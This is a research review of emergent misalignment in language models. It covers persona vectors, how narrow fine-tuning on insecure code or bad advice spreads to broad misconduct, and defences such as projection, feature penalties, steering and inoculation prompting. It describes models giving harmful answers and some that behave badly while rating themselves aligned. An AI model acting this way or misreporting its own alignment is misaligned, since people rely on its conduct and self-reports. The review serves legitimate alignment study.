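Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked persona vectors through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, using its published checkpoints. They extracted a working vector for evil after only 0.22% of pretraining. The vector may have formed earlier, since the method needs a model that can already write fluent text. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one, but they still steered the finished chat model. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed but did not remove the directions.

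Results were much the same in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, except that vectors for evil from the earlier Apertus checkpoints had almost no effect on the chat version. So there is good evidence that pretraining builds directions for bad character, but the evidence that these directions always persist in the model people use is weaker. It also hasn't been shown that narrow training would strengthen the same vector obtained by asking OLMo to be evil.

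Vetter and colleagues asked what kind of text such features respond to. The developers of their four models haven't released the pretraining data, so the researchers substituted one million web documents from an open pretraining collection, spread evenly over 24 topics. They ranked the documents by how strongly each one activated 23 features that could cause misalignment.

The top-ranked documents included fan pages about villains, first-person accounts of abuse and coercive control, and blog posts full of mockery. Much of this text isn't harmful in itself. Features related to sarcasm activated on documents about many subjects that shared only an ironic tone. This fits the idea that the model learned these features because they helped it predict what certain characters and writers would say next. But the ranking shows only a correlation, and nobody has yet removed such documents from pretraining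 to check whether the features still form.

Vetter and colleagues also tried the reverse and fine-tuned the models on the documents. They used each document as an answer, wrote a question to match it, and cleaned up the formatting but kept the human wording. After this training, at most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and in that worst case 32% were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers, using the same documents only as inspiration. Training on this set made up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent.

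Content explains part of the difference, because synthetic answers inspired by random documents gave 4.0% in Gemma 3 under the same settings. The rest comes from the format of the answers or the way language models write, and the experiment can't separate the two. Wang and colleagues had a similar result with GPT-4o. Training on flawed human-written data barely activated the toxic persona feature, and most of the misaligned answers came from models that had become somewhat incoherent.

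Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning links a character the model already knows to the role of the assistant, rather than teaching it a new one. They suggest that synthetic dialogue does this efficiently because it shows the assistant speaking as that character. If so, the existence of the direction is only part of the explanation, because something in the training also has to make the link.

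### Causing misbehaviour and spreading the lesson

Steering experiments show that a model misbehaves when its activations are moved along one of these directions. The evidence is strong, since the result holds in GPT-4o, four smaller open models and several versions of Qwen, usually with random controls. But these experiments don't show that the direction causes narrow training to have broad effects, because the researcher moves the activations directly and the model learns nothing. For that to be true, the training data must push the model along the direction, and the effects must be less broad when the data don't.

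Narrow training usually moves models this way. Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning shifts a model along a persona vector and how much the model shows the corresponding trait.

However, a feature can become more active without the model misbehaving. When only 5% of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active while the misalignment score was still zero. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much narrow training increased a feature's activation and how much misalignment that feature could cause. When they fine-tuned models on raw web documents, 21 of the 23 targeted features became more active, but the models mostly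 began to write like web pages. A more active feature is probably an early sign of misalignment in some cases and harmless in others.

Wang and colleagues also examined why training would strengthen the feature. They steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature and measured its loss on each training set. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Gradient descent on incorrect advice can therefore lower the loss by strengthening the feature.

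The feature corresponds to the shared weight in the two-topic example. But steering changes the activity directly, while training has to find a weight change that produces the same activity. The experiment doesn't measure how large that weight change would be, and its size depends on the update rule's metric.

Nadaf's measurement of the first training step suggests that the direction accounts for only part of what gradient descent does. He prepared one misaligned and one aligned answer to each test question and calculated how the first step of fine-tuning would change the model's preference between them. Insecure code shifted the preference towards the misaligned answer more than the teaching version of the same code did, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift they shared. When adjusted for gradient size, a step on harmless chat favoured the misaligned answers more than a step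 on insecure code did. Most of this early movement therefore can't come from bad intent in the data, and looks more like the by-product that the update-rule hypothesis predicts.

To distinguish inference about the author from the accumulation of side effects, Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. Judged by the probability of misaligned answers alone, the mixture did more harm than a model made by adding together four separately trained weight changes. When he also counted the change in aligned answers, the mixture did less harm. The judge's ratings were 26.9% for the mixture and 15.4% on average for single domains, a difference that could easily be chance. The result leans towards inference, but it depends too much on the choice of measure to be strong evidence.

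Removing the direction after narrow training eliminates only part of the misaligned behaviour. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a misaligned model's activations, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Drake and Eberstadt's ablation cut the rate by roughly half. Either these models also produce misaligned answers in other ways, or removal at a few layers doesn't fully block the direction's effect.

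Drake and Eberstadt came closest to deliberately making training use the direction. They added it to a 7-billion-parameter model's activations throughout full fine-tuning on insecure code, and the finished model was no more misaligned than one steered with a random direction. This null result is compatible with either hypothesis. If training uses the direction, adding it should have helped misalignment spread, but adding it also reduces how much the weights need to change to produce the persona. Chen and colleagues use this effect to prevent unwanted traits by adding the persona vector during fine-tuning so that the weights don't have to supply it.

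## Is the shared part a persona, or closeness to the training data?

A direction can exist before narrow training without representing a character. Researchers who agree that narrow training works through existing representations still disagree about what those representations have in common.

On the *persona view*, the model has a general representation of a badly behaved speaker, and narrow training makes the assistant speak as that character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) summarises the theory behind this view, the persona selection model. On this theory, later training selects the assistant from the characters the model learned in pretraining, and training on insecure code shifts that selection towards a malicious or sarcastic character.

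On the *similarity view*, narrow training changes a model's answers to questions it represents much like the training examples, and the change fades as questions become less similar to those examples. This explanation doesn't require a general character. On the newer *disbelief view*, misalignment comes from training a model to assert things it represents as false.

These views make different predictions. If there is one persona, models trained on different bad data should end up alike, and the change should appear on every kind of question. If similarity matters, the effect should vary with the dataset and weaken as questions become less like the training data. If disbelief matters, training on harmless errors should be enough to cause the change, provided the model can tell they are errors.

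### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues tested the similarity view on 12 model-dataset pairs. They fully fine-tuned six open models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. For test questions, they sampled 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept the 822 that a small model answered harmfully when told to be evil.

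Before any narrow training, the researchers ran each original model on the training and test prompts and recorded its middle-layer activity at the last token of each prompt. They defined a test prompt's distance from the training data as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activity and the average activity over the training prompts. After the narrow training, GPT-5.4 scored how evil each model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

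Prompts closer to the centre got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and score. In the original models the correlation was −0.07, even though their scores also varied by more than 20 points. So the pattern isn't just that some questions always get worse answers.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, put them in bins of at most 20 and correlated the bin averages, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the correlation at the best layer for each model, although it appeared at many layers.

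Another problem is that distance from the training data may be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. Some prompts, such as a request to translate a sentence, leave little room for harm, and for the three advice datasets these prompts also tended to lie further from the training data. Insecure code showed no strong link between distance and open-endedness, yet in four insecure-code models tested on the unfiltered 2,000 prompts, the average correlation between distance and evil was still about −0.75.

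Zhang and colleagues got related results with LoRA. They predicted how harmless the model's answer to each test question would be after narrow training, using the activity that the question produced before training. The predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation in harmlessness between questions. This doesn't favour similarity to the training data over a persona, because the predictions used only the test questions and may have picked out those that invite harm.

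Their other measurement did involve the training data. They calculated how much of each test question's original activity lay within the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activity. The activity of questions with more overlap later shifted more like that of the training prompts. At a middle layer, overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for random directions. At the last layer it explained only 26%. But a similar shift in activity need not mean an equally harmful answer.

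In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) controlled the similarity between training and test prompts by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one combination and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject, so closeness to the training data seems to depend more on the task than on the subject.

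They repeated the experiment with a small model trained from scratch on an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence. They trained the model to always give one of the two, then fine-tuned it to give the other in a single combination of task and domain. The model also switched answers in other combinations, and did so more in those that were more similar to the fine-tuned one.

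That language contains nothing evil, so graded spread doesn't require a human-like villain persona. But the experiment can't rule out every general switch, because the model had learned to prefer one set of answers everywhere, and fine-tuning may have weakened that preference.

### A direction that did not transfer

If all narrow training strengthened one persona, a misaligned direction from one model should work in another. The convergent directions that Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. But as Nadaf points out, every model in that comparison was a LoRA fine-tune of the same checkpoint. All three datasets also consisted of requests for advice.

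Li and colleagues extended the comparison to code and also rewrote existing datasets in a different format while keeping the content. In the code version of the medical data, for example, the user asks for a function, and the function's return value contains the bad advice.

| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
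| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Format seems to matter more than subject. The directions for medical advice and odd tastes in music closely match when both datasets are written as chat, even though the subjects have little in common.

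Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model they had trained on medical advice. Before any removal, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction cut the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

This is strong evidence against a single direction that works in every model. If the code direction were unrelated to the medical model's misbehaviour, removing it should have had little effect, so the increase needs another explanation. The code direction may include aspects of format or content that helped the medical model answer safely. The comparison doesn't include removing a random direction, which would show how much of the increase comes from any disturbance to that layer.

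Writing the same content as code instead of advice also reduced the misalignment it caused, with an average drop of 52.5%. The similarity view explains this easily, because most test questions look more like requests for advice than requests for functions. The view also fits the finding by Dubiński and colleagues that asking for a Python string brought out misalignment in a model trained partly on insecure code.

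A defender of the persona view could reply that the format changes the evidence about the speaker's intent. A false statement from an assistant to a patient is plainly bad advice, but the same sentence returned by a function might be a test case or a placeholder. The rewriting changes both the apparent intent and how close the prompts are to the training data, so the 52.5% drop doesn't show which view is right.

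*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports that misaligned directions differ between domains and concludes that its datasets share no single "evilness" vector. But its models became misaligned after training on aligned data, so the result may not apply to models trained on harmful examples.

There is also good evidence that models trained on different kinds of advice use some of the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the fine-tuned output of each attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another, into the original model and measured how far the activity moved towards the misaligned direction. The same three heads had among the five largest effects in all three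 models.

Restoring the original outputs of each model's top five heads reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing random heads in the same layers didn't reduce the rates, which averaged 55.3% and 42.6%. In the medical model, the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with 33.5% for random heads. The test used only nine questions, and Haseeb and Tahir didn't include a model trained on code, the case in which the shared direction failed for Li and colleagues.

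Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, found that weight changes from different narrow tasks were also similar, and that models made by blending those changes remained harmful. Together, these results suggest that similar datasets lead to similar internal changes, but they don't show that all bad data leads to similar changes.

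### Overlapping features

Directions could agree in some cases and not in others because of how networks store features. A space with 5,120 dimensions has at most 5,120 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than 5,120 features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*.

If training moves the activity by α along one feature's direction, the activity also moves along every other feature's direction by α times the cosine of the angle between the two. It moves half as far along a neighbour with a cosine of 0.5, and not at all along a feature at right angles. If the feature for bad medical advice has several harmful neighbours, strengthening it strengthens them too.

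Minegishi and colleagues (2026) develop this account in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi's team compared the training data, including the answers, with a harmful direction and confirmed that a shared geometry pushes the model's output towards harm.

Under this account, the model doesn't need a single feature for evil. The apparent persona could be a cluster of harmful features with similar directions, and different datasets could affect different features in the cluster first. That would be consistent with both the family of ten features that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o and the high similarity among advice models. The account doesn't by itself explain why removing the code direction made the medical model worse.

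### Models that act badly but describe themselves as aligned

A single malicious character should be fairly consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, checked this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on six datasets and comparing how each model behaved with how it described itself.

The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100% of trials when given descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which they resembled. They also tended to recognise their own harmful answers when shown one beside an alternative. The financial model did so in 99% of cases.

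The models trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice always chose the aligned description, but they also behaved badly. The researchers counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each question, and found that it was harmful 65% of the time for the insecure-code model, 92% for the legal model and 97% for the security model. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its own harmful ones only 14% of the time.

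Format doesn't explain the split, because the legal and security datasets also contain advice. The split was also incomplete, since all three of these models rated themselves somewhat more misaligned than the original model did. A preliminary analysis found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles within every model, so training could change one without changing the other.

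The same analysis gives some support for a shared representation. A linear readout of harmful behaviour fitted to one model worked well on the others, including models from the other group. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, because models can represent harmfulness in a common way that a readout detects, while the difference between their good and bad answers also reflects format, content and style.

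A more flexible persona theory could accommodate these inconsistencies. Costa and Vicente propose that narrow training may also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct and stable. They had models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o gave 19% of its answers at the ends of the scale before narrow training, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code.

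Repeated answers in the same role also became less stable. Across four model families, measured stability fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general. The larger drop after insecure code suggests that harmful data does some extra damage, but it doesn't show that this damage causes the harmful answers to unrelated questions.

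### Training against a model's beliefs

*Knowingly Wrong* provides the main support for the disbelief view. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports rules. They sorted the answers into five levels by how wrong they were. For example, a mildly wrong answer places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

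Misalignment on unrelated questions rose as the training answers became more wrong, going from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme in arithmetic. Across the four subjects, the less probability the original model gave to the training answers, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 in absolute value on the standard questions. After training, the model stated wrong answers in open conversation but still preferred the right ones on multiple-choice questions.

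The questions were much the same at every level, so distance between prompts can't explain this pattern. Closeness may predict which questions are affected, but the training answers determine how the behaviour changes and by how much.

A second experiment changed one fact at a time. For each of 12 recent events, the researchers generated two sets of answers that asserted the same false outcome. They produced one set by telling a model to state the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the other by describing a coherent world in which the outcome was true. They removed the instructions and descriptions before fine-tuning, so the trained model saw only questions and answers.

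The instructed version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers also used a truthfulness probe, a linear readout of whether the model's activity represents a statement as true. Among models trained on the instructed version, misalignment rose with how far the probe still scored the true fact above the false one. The correlation was 0.96 on the standard questions and 0.77 on another set. One fact, about Pluto, was a clear exception.

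These correlations come from only a dozen facts and one main model. Even when the probe showed the same remaining belief in the truth, misalignment rose more slowly in models trained on the coherent story, so belief in the truth can't be the whole cause.

The size of the error could also explain part of the first experiment's result more simply. In the first-order formula, a change in output depends on the kernel times the error. The error is larger when the model gives the training answer a lower probability, so wildly wrong answers should produce larger early updates whether or not the model represents them as dishonest. Comparing models whose weights had moved by the same amount would help separate these explanations.

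The persona view can accommodate some of these results if a speaker who knowingly gives wrong answers counts as a dishonest character. As the training answers got more wrong, the models shifted most along persona vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. But those vectors detected the falsehood without predicting how much misalignment it caused. Their readings were similar for the instructed and coherent versions of the same false fact, which caused different amounts of misalignment.

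### What remains of the persona view

Different kinds of bad data don't seem to all activate one consistent evil persona. A single persona would conflict with the near-zero cosines, the failed transfer and the models that behave badly while describing themselves as aligned. Li and colleagues also found that prompting a model to be evil doesn't reproduce the distance pattern.

The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that models have several related features for bad conduct and different datasets strengthen different ones. Work by Wang, Nadaf and Vetter and colleagues shows that steering a single feature can still cause broad misconduct. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, also found that a general solution reached a lower loss than a narrow one and was more robust to disturbance. This supports the idea that training can use something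 general, although it needn't be a character.

The best evidence for a general switch may be that misalignment is easy to undo. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on good answers, almost any combination of task and subject brought misalignment close to zero, whatever the model had been misaligned on. If the spread depended only on closeness to the training data, training on good summaries of sports news should have done little for a model that gave bad medical advice. A strong representation of the normal assistant, shared across tasks, would explain the broad recovery.

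But the weaker claim also predicts less, because if the persona can vary with subject, format and self-description, a researcher has to train the model to find out which version appears. Distance from the training data at least lets the researcher predict before training which questions are most at risk.

Similarity and persona are also less opposed than they look, because a persona feature would itself make inputs similar. At any layer, the representation similarity in the kernel can be split as

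a(x) · a(xᵢ) = p(x)p(xᵢ) + t(x) · t(xᵢ),

where p is the strength of the activity along a persona direction and t is everything else, including topic, task and format. If the first term were much larger than the second and varied little between questions, the lesson would spread almost evenly. The distance results suggest that the second term matters a great deal.

Both terms describe the model's activity, which Li and colleagues measured before narrow training began. The way the original model arranged its inputs predicted where the misbehaviour would appear, so their result supports the representation hypothesis even if no persona exists. The result doesn't exclude a role for the update rule. All 12 models learned by gradient descent, and inputs with similar activity probably also have similar gradient signals, so distance may predict the spread partly because those signals are similar.

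## Does removing the shared direction stop the spillover under gradient descent?

The distance between prompts predicts where misbehaviour appears, but this correlation can't show what would happen if the model couldn't use the shared representation. Several groups have tested this by stopping the model from using a particular direction during training, while keeping gradient descent and the bad data. If shared representations cause the spread, the model should still learn the bad code or bad advice, but its answers to unrelated questions should stay good.

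### Projection during training

The usual method is projection. Let h be the activity at some layer and v a direction of length 1. The dot product v · h measures how far the activity extends along v, and projection subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (v · h)v.

The new activity has no component along v, and everything at right angles to v is unchanged. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) derives this formula as the smallest change to h that brings its component along v to zero. The formula for removing a subspace is h′ = h − QQᵀh, where the columns of the matrix Q span the subspace, have length 1, and are at right angles to each other.

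During fine-tuning, the experimenter applies the projection formula at chosen layers, at every token and on every forward pass, so the next layer receives activity with no component along v. Backpropagation also runs through the projection, which removes the same component from the gradient. The gradient passing back through that point therefore can't push earlier layers to produce more or less activity along v. After training, the experimenter tests the model without the projection.

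The two-topic example shows how removing the shared direction should stop the spillover. The medical request was (3, 1, 0) and the financial request (3, 0, 1), with the shared feature first. Projecting out the shared feature turns them into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With a learning rate of 1, the delta rule corrects the medical error in one step and reaches the weights (0, 1, 0). When the shared feature returns at test time, its weight is still zero, so the network has learned the narrow rule and outputs 1 for the medical request and 0 for the financial one.

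In a deep network, projecting out the shared direction v removes it from both the forward activity and the backpropagated signal. The kernel multiplies representation similarity by signal agreement, so projection affects both terms. If spillover falls, the direction matters, but the result doesn't show which term was responsible.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced this use of projection in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They found the directions by comparing a model before and after it became misaligned, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Drake and Eberstadt report that the PCA version reduced misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. This result shows that gradient descent depends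 on these directions, but it doesn't show that they existed before fine-tuning, because they came from a model that was already misaligned.

Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version with a single misaligned persona direction. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA and projected the direction out at a band of late layers. Ordinary training made 4.75% of answers misaligned. Projecting out the direction reduced this to 1.6%, while projecting out a random direction left it at 4.4%.

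The model with the persona direction removed wrote insecure code about as often as the one with a random direction removed (8.0% against 10.4%), so the drop in misalignment probably isn't due to weaker learning of the narrow task. But the rate after ordinary training was about 28%, so if the figures are on the same scale, removing either direction left the model with much less of the narrow skill. The experiment used only one training run per condition.

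### Nadaf's result

Nadaf extracted a subspace from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and removed the subspace by projecting out up to four directions at each of three middle layers. None of 2,100 answers were misaligned across three training runs and 83 groups of questions, compared with 27.7% without the projection. Removing a random subspace of the same size at the same layers left the rate at 27.5%.

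The result held when Nadaf removed the subspace's overlap with the model's usual assistant direction, and when he trained on dangerous sports advice instead. After a second pass through the training data, the rate was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without the projection. The answers also became more coherent, so the projection didn't lower the rate simply by breaking the model.

Removing a random four-dimensional subspace is a weak control because it hardly disturbs the model. Such a subspace holds on average less than a thousandth of the activation vector's squared length, whereas the model uses the persona subspace heavily. A fairer control would remove four directions that the model uses just as heavily for something else, such as writing style.

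A bigger problem is that the trained behaviour disappeared too. Nadaf measured "narrow adherence", here the share of answers to financial questions in which the model gives the reckless advice it was trained to give. It fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although he had decided in advance to allow a drop of at most five percentage points. We would expect a model that gives no bad financial advice to give good answers elsewhere, whatever usually causes the effects of narrow training to spread.

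The two measures aren't independent, because both use the judge's alignment score. An answer counts as adherent if it scores below 50, and as broadly misaligned if it scores below 30 on an unrelated question. Anything that raises alignment scores everywhere will therefore bring both measures to zero. A model trained on harmless data kept an adherence of 1.000 under the same projection, but this doesn't rule out a general rise in alignment scores, because for harmless data a high score counts as success.

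There are at least three possible explanations for the missing behaviour. The model may have been unable to learn reckless advice without the subspace, because being a reckless adviser is already part of the general bad character. The projection may have removed its ability to represent any distinctive character. Or the model may have learned to give reckless advice in a way that worked only with the projection on, which the tests would have missed because they were all run with it off. Testing the same models with the projection on would help distinguish the third explanation from the other two.

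### The weight-gradient control

Nadaf also removed the subspace from the weight gradient instead of the activity. In LoRA, the columns of B determine the directions in which the trained addition BA can change a layer's output. He collected the subspaces from the three layers into a matrix U with at most 12 columns and replaced each gradient of B with

(I − UUᵀ)∇B,

where I is the identity matrix. The filter is meant to stop the trained weights from writing directly along the subspace. The forward pass stays as it was, so the model can still represent and use the subspace.

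The multiplier I − UUᵀ acts as a metric that rules out certain weight changes. In effect, the experiment changes the update rule while keeping the starting model and the data the same.

| Intervention during training | Weights trained | Misaligned answers | Narrow adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Seven types of matrix | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed from activity | Seven types | 0.0% | 0.000 |
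| Random subspace removed from activity | Seven types | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| None | Two types | 26.7% | 0.801 |
| Persona subspace removed from weight gradient | Two types | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Only the persona part of the weight gradient kept | Two types | 11.5% | 0.507 |

Filtering the gradient so that the update rule couldn't write to the subspace changed neither the misalignment spillover nor performance on the narrow task. The misalignment did vanish when the model couldn't use the subspace, so at face value the two experiments favour the representation hypothesis.

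But two differences between the experiments complicate the comparison. The activity experiments trained seven types of weight matrix, while the gradient experiments trained only the two types that write a layer's results back into the main stream of activity. This alone probably doesn't explain the outcome, because the unfiltered runs had similar rates of misalignment (27.7% and 26.7%). The difference in narrow adherence is more serious, because one intervention abolished the trained behaviour and the other left it intact. The experiments therefore didn't compare spillover between models that had learned the same behaviour.

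The filter was also a mild change to the update rule, blocking at most 12 of 5,120 output directions. A weight change that avoids the subspace can still increase activity there, because later layers transform what earlier ones write. For example, a change at layer 15 could write along an unblocked direction that causes layer 20 to produce activity inside the subspace. Projection removes such activity wherever it comes from. Nadaf similarly proposes that training writes the misaligned disposition indirectly, although the experiment doesn't trace the path.

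He also took eight directions from the weight changes of three already misaligned models and prevented a new fine-tune from writing to them. The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers, a more sensitive measure, fell 3.6 times as far as when he blocked a random subspace, but the statistical evidence was borderline. The model also became much worse at portraying a capable bad author on request. These tests suggest that small restrictions on the update don't prevent the spread, but an update rule that distributes changes very differently could still have an effect.

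### A penalty that preserved the bad advice

An experiment that preserved the narrow behaviour gives better evidence for the representation hypothesis. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for sparse-autoencoder features that caused misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduced it when weakened in a misaligned one. They selected 20 features at layer 20 and added a penalty to the training loss:

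total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty.

The penalty is the square of how far a selected feature has moved from its value in the original model in the direction associated with misalignment. If the feature hasn't moved that way, the penalty is zero. So the model can keep using the features as before, but strengthening them raises the loss by an amount proportional to λ.

Ordinary training on bad financial advice made 40% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%, and a very large one cut it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then used the features they had found with financial advice to constrain training in six domains. At one setting, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still gave the bad advice they were trained to give, with a relative drop of only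 about 4%. Penalising random features didn't have the same effect.

The penalised models had learned nearly the same narrow behaviour as unpenalised ones, so weaker learning can't explain the drop in spillover. Since the features came from one domain and worked in others, the models must also have used some of the same features for different kinds of bad advice. The 20 features could represent a family of related personas rather than a single one.

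However, the misalignment returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze every layer after the penalised one, so changes to the later layers weren't needed. When they replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activity with the original model's while it wrote its answers, the misalignment disappeared. They searched again and found other features at layer 20 that could produce misalignment. Penalising these as well as the original set kept the misalignment rate consistently lower.

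Gradient descent had apparently found another way to produce the spillover through the same layer. Nadaf notes that Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they penalised a persona direction, because training re-created the trait along other directions. If the first set of features were the only cause of the spread, the model should have settled on the narrow rule as training continued. Other shared features or a tendency of gradient descent itself could have still favoured a broad solution, and this experiment doesn't show which.

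### Steering during training

Steering adds a fixed amount of a direction instead of removing whatever amount is present. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned persona direction. Misaligned answers rose from an average of 24.2% to 49.7% across three training runs. Steering with random vectors of the same size gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

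Training that compensates for the steering can explain the increase. Suppose the training answers are easiest to produce when activity along the persona direction is 2, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights to add 2. If the experimenter subtracts 4 on every pass, the weights must add 6 to reach the same total. When the steering stops, the value is 6 instead of 2.

Chen and colleagues' preventative steering does the reverse. It adds 2 along the direction during training, so the weights don't have to supply anything, and the model returns to 0 when the steering stops. The same explanation fits both results, even though they look contradictory. Projection differs from both because it keeps the total along the direction at zero whatever the weights supply, which leaves nothing to compensate for.

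Whether removing the direction works probably depends more on the type of operation than on the type of data. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removal works for insecure code, where the harm is hidden, but can backfire for openly bad advice. However, Nadaf eliminated misalignment from openly bad financial advice by projection, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu greatly reduced it with a penalty. But both used LoRA, while the steering experiment used full fine-tuning, so the training method could also contribute to the difference.

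The increase to 49.7% is good evidence that gradient descent adjusts activity along the persona direction while it learns bad medical advice, because random directions had no such effect. It is weaker evidence of how much the direction contributes to ordinary training, because a model pushed far from its normal activity might compensate on any dataset. Training on good medical advice with the same steering would show how much of the increase depends on the advice being bad.

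### Inoculation prompting

A third kind of intervention changes what the training examples imply about the speaker, rather than the network itself. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and left it out at test time. In GPT-4.1, this greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, examples of cheating on a task's scoring, and unpopular aesthetic preferences. The models still showed the narrow behaviours at test time.

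Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction accounts for the apparent malice. Without it, insecure code is improbable output for a helpful assistant, and training can make it more probable by making the assistant more malicious in general. With the instruction, the model already gives bad behaviour a higher probability. The error in the first-order formula is therefore smaller for that behaviour, which leaves mainly the details of the code to learn.

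Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors worked, but a similar instruction that mentioned only writing code for users did not. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions tend to work better if they already produce the unwanted behaviour before training.

Tan and colleagues also created such an association from scratch. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capital letters when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. With "You are Bob" in the training prompt, the model learned to use capitals but learned much less of the tendency to answer in Spanish, about as if the prompt had asked for Spanish directly. The name had this effect only because the model had already learned to associate Bob with Spanish. "You are Alice"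 was less effective at keeping the model from learning to use capitals, so the method isn't fully reliable even in a simple case.

Drake and Eberstadt used a prompt that described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise the user had requested. In Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and the model's activations hardly moved along the persona direction. But the share of its code that was insecure also fell, from about 28% to 10%. Their model may have lost more of the narrow behaviour than GPT-4.1 did because their prompt gave a reason for the insecure code itself, while the "evil assistant" prompt described the character of the assistant writing it.

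A smaller error might just mean that the model learns less of everything. Nadaf checked this at the first training step. A prompt that made the bad behaviour unsurprising reduced the step's push towards misaligned answers about ten times as much as a scrambled prompt of the same length. The reduction remained after he adjusted for the size of the step, so the prompt had changed the direction of the update. He didn't train these models to the end to see whether the difference lasted.

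The method changes how the model represents the training examples and therefore changes the gradient, so it can't separate the two hypotheses. The same is true of the teaching-material control, which Tan and colleagues regard as a kind of inoculation. The method does show that training on the same bad code can cause much less spillover when there is another explanation for the code. That would be hard to understand if the spillover were only damage from moving many weights at once.

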